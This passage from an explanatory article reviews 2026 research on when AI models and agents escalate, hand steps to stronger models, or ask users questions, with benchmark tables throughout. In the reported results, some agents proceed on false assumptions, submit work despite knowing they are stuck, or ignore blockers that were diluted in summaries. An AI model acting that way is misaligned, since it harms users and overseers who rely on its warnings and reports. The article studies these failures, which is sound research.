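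| Model | Neither | Cost statement | More reasoning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 62.0% | 63.9% | 61.9% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 64.7% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 87.1% |

Neither change did much for Qwen alone, but the two together helped. GPT-5 mini improved with each change alone, perhaps because it always does at least a little reasoning. The conditions with more reasoning used only 50 cases each, compared with 250 for the others, so small differences in those conditions mean little.

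Supervised fine-tuning worked much better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5 9B on worked examples in which the model takes the accuracy from the hint, multiplies the error rate by the cost ratio and escalates if the result is above 1. With an accuracy of 91% and a ratio of 4, the result is 0.09 × 4 = 0.36, so the model should implement its prediction. The trained model always made the right choice in 11 of 12 combinations of task and wording, and did so 98.3% of the time in the other. It scored 100% on the film task, which was not in its training data.

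Without the hint, the model's score fell to about 84%. It still did the arithmetic correctly but made up the accuracy, usually choosing a figure between 75% and 85%. Even 84% overstates its ability, because the test used cost ratios from 2 to 50. A model that always assumed 80% accuracy would implement everything at a ratio of 2, escalate everything at 50, and be right in most cases. At a ratio of 4, where the choice depends on the real accuracy, the trained model was right only 48–68% of the time.

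The training therefore taught the model to apply a rule to a known accuracy, but not to recognise when its own predictions were reliable. A company could supply the accuracy from its records, such as 65% on guarantee questions, but then a line of code could apply the threshold just as well.

### Agents that act over many steps

An agent is a model that works through a task by taking actions with tools. If the support assistant can order spare parts, it might order a pump for the wrong machine and arrange delivery before saying that it isn't sure of the model number. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, argue that an agent's uncertainty signal needs earliness as well as calibration, meaning it should appear while recovery is still possible.

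A model can also have high confidence in every step but a low chance of finishing the task. If each of 20 steps has a 97% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is 54%. Real errors tend to cluster in the same runs, so this calculation is too pessimistic. In one of Lin and colleagues' tests, multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps predicted that 49% of runs would get through them without an error, but 62% did.

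At every step, agents had to state the chance that the whole task would succeed. Each HotpotQA question required a few searches, while ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, allowed up to 50 steps. The table shows the stated chance minus the actual success rate, in percentage points.

| Model and task | Early in the run | Late in the run |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, HotpotQA | −10 | +29 |
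| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | +25 | +61 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, ALFWorld | −12 | +42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ALFWorld | +30 | +83 |

All four agents were badly overconfident late in the run, although Gemini's late figure comes from only 13 measurements. On ALFWorld, this is partly because successful runs finish early. Most runs still going near step 50 are failing, and the agents didn't lower their forecasts enough.

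The step number alone predicted success better there than the agents' stated chances did. Its AUROC was 0.76 for Qwen's runs and 0.77 for Llama's, compared with 0.53 and 0.29 for the stated chances. Llama's 0.29 is below 0.5, so its forecasts tended to be higher in the runs that failed. On HotpotQA, where most runs took about three steps, the step number was much less useful, and Gemini's forecasts ranked its runs better. For long tasks, a company could reasonably start by flagging runs that take unusually long.

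But that flag would often come too late. ALFWorld's planner can calculate how many steps remain to the goal, so Lin and colleagues could find the first action that took each agent further from it. In runs with such an error, it came on average 35% of the way through for Qwen and 20% for Llama. Qwen's stated confidence in that action averaged 86% and Llama's 84%, so a rule that escalated actions with confidence below 80% would probably have missed a typical first error.

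In about 60% of these runs, the agents got back to where they had been before the error, but only 10% of Qwen's runs and 8% of Llama's went on to succeed, because the repairs had used up too many of the 50 steps. An agent with more time might recover more often, and both models are small, so these figures are weak evidence of how the best current agents handle long tasks.

### Passing single steps to a stronger model

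An agent can hand over one difficult step instead of the whole task. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) adapts the cost rule to this situation, so that the agent should hand over once the expected cost of continuing exceeds that of deferring. In that analysis, the avoidable cost comes from poor calibration, mainly from confident mistakes. Lin and colleagues' first errors are confident mistakes.

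Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026), in *ReDAct*, tested such handovers between two models. A cheap model proposes each action, and software passes the step to an expensive model if the cheap one's uncertainty is above a threshold. The software reads the uncertainty from the probabilities of the words in the proposed action, so the cheap model never has to admit any doubt. They set the threshold to give about five handovers per run, or roughly 15% of steps. These are the results for one pair of models on 400 ALFWorld tasks:

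| Set-up | Success rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 80B alone | 68% | $9 |
| Random steps passed to GPT-5.2 | 77% | $14 |
| Uncertain steps passed to GPT-5.2 | 81% | $16 |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 78% | $45 |

The combination matched the expensive model at about a third of its cost. But random handovers produced about 70% of the improvement, so most of the benefit came from using a better model now and then. Using the uncertainty signal to choose when to hand over added about 4 points, with margins of error of a few points.

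On ALFWorld, most handovers came late in the run, because the cheap model became less certain as a failing attempt went on. The higher success rate suggests that late help can still turn some failing runs into successes, but five handovers per task would be far too many for a human colleague. A stricter threshold would reduce the number, but the remaining handovers would probably come even later, when uncertainty is highest.

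### Do agents ask when instructions are incomplete?

Asking the user a question often takes less of a person's time than a handoff, because the agent keeps working once it has the answer. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents ask when they need to. They took 300 coding and database tasks and created three to five gaps in each by removing information, making it ambiguous or adding a contradiction. One task is about "quick pit stops" in motor racing but doesn't define "quick". The agent could question a simulated person, who answered only if the question targeted one of the gaps.

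The table shows the share of tasks that each agent completed in at least one of three attempts, and the share of gaps it resolved by asking.

| Model | Database: full information | Database: had to ask | Database: gaps resolved | Code: full information | Code: had to ask | Code: gaps resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 67% | 2% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 67% | 1% | 27% |
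| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 85% | 5% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 69% | 9% | 35% |

The completion rates are low partly because an agent had to resolve every gap. An agent with an independent 61% chance of resolving each of four gaps would resolve all four in 14% of attempts, and would do so at least once in three attempts 36% of the time. That is close to Claude's 39% on database tasks, so missed gaps could explain most of the drop. The researchers also kept only tasks that agents almost never completed without asking. Ordinary work contains many gaps that a sensible guess can fill, so the drop there should be much smaller.

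The models failed in different ways. The GPT models rarely asked and went ahead on false assumptions. Claude more often recognised that it was stuck, but sometimes submitted its work anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues saw a similar pattern in AbstentionBench.

Trinh and colleagues also trained Qwen3 32B to ask better questions. The model earned 0.3 points for each question that targeted a gap, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and received a final bonus of up to 1 point for the share of gaps it found. A question with probability $q$ of being useful earns $0.3q - 0.1(1-q)$ on average before the bonus, so asking raises the expected reward whenever $q$ is above 25%. A company with busy staff might want a larger penalty. On 30 new tasks of each type, the trained model found more gaps, asked fewer irrelevant questions and completed more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved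 its questions on coding tasks, and vice versa, which suggests that it learned something general about when to ask.

Newer models do much better. Muse Wonder 1.0 leads Scale Labs' current ranking on this test with 79.7, followed by MuseSpark 1.3 with 66.9 and GPT-6 Astra with 65.3. All three scores are higher than the best original results for both completing tasks and asking good questions. Software around the model can also help. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that agents left to decide for themselves often miss necessary questions. Its method collects many possible questions, then filters out the unnecessary ones. It found more of the necessary questions than the coding agents Claude Code and OpenHands did with the same underlying model.

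### When should an agent ask?

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how quickly an answer becomes less useful as a run goes on. They removed information from 84 tasks and supplied it at a fixed point in the run, whether or not the agent had asked. The table shows the share of tasks completed in at least one of three attempts. Each column covers only 18 to 28 combinations of model and task, so small differences could be due to chance.

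| When the information arrived | Tool use: missing goal | Tool use: missing data source | Code repair: missing goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the start | 80% | 57% | 83% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% | 86% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% | 81% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% | 67% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% | 81% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% | 71% |
| Never | 40% | 33% | 46% |

In the tool-use tasks, an agent that didn't know its goal had to find out almost immediately, while information about a data source lost its value more gradually. In code repair, learning the goal 90% of the way through still raised the completion rate from 46% to 71%, which contradicts the claim in the paper's summary that any clarification after the halfway point is worse than none. One likely reason late clarification helped is that an agent can rewrite code more easily than it can undo a series of actions in other systems.

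Many gaps appear only during the work, so an agent can't ask about everything at the start. In Trinh and colleagues' database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the instructions. An agent should probably confirm the goal at the start and ask about details as soon as it finds them missing.

Gulati and colleagues also ran three agents through 100 sessions each of simulated office work and let them decide when to ask questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Every task had something missing, so asking in half of them isn't obviously too much, though the paper calls GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier". It is also hard to tell how much asking late hurt the results, since the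 timing of answers about the goal made no reliable difference in these office tasks.

Human input can also come too early. *HAS-Bench* (2026) examined 13 tasks that agents completed under one arrangement for human participation but failed under another. An LLM judge attributed seven of the failures to premature intervention and the other six to redundant or distracting input.

Even a well-timed warning is useful only if the next person or agent to act still treats it as a warning. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that correctly identified a reason not to proceed (a blocker) and then passed the work to another agent. After several rounds of summarising, 97.2% of the blockers no longer stopped the next agent, even though the text often still mentioned the issue. When they passed on the blocker's status directly, it always remained in effect. At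 the support desk, a summary could shorten "do not order the pump until the customer confirms the model" to "model number unconfirmed", so a separate status field would be safer.

### How often Claude Code asks in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers about 500,000 real sessions with Claude Code. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On the most complex tasks, it asked in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted it in 7.1%, according to a summary by the software company Cosmic.

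Claude Code stopped most often to offer the user a choice between approaches, which accounted for 35% of stops. In another 21%, it needed test results or other diagnostic information. Only 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Another 12% were to request missing credentials or access, and 11% were to get approval, which an agent may need even when it is certain what to do. Claude itself sorted the stops into these categories, so the percentages are approximate.

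The agent asks more questions on harder tasks, which suggests that it has some sense of its own uncertainty. But Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as Plan Mode, in which it plans before it acts, may affect the rates. The data also come from one product, used mostly for programming, where people can test results more easily than in many other kinds of work.

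Users' interruptions give a rough idea of the questions Claude Code should have asked. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent. If that share also holds for the most complex tasks, users stepped in for these reasons in about 2% of turns on those tasks. Claude Code may not have been able to anticipate some of these interruptions, and the figure leaves out mistakes users didn't notice.

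Suppose there are 1,000 turns on the most complex tasks. Claude Code asks in 164 and the user interrupts in 71, which leaves at least 765 with neither. The published rates would be the same whether 5% of those turns (about 38) or 20% (153) contained an error that nobody flagged.

Customer-service figures can also miss the assistant's mistakes. Intercom's live test found that its new router increased the share of conversations resolved, but a conversation could count as resolved if the customer accepted a wrong answer and left. Similarly, the handoff rate may fall because the assistant is making fewer mistakes or because it is admitting fewer of them. To tell which, a company has to check a random sample of the cases that nobody escalated.
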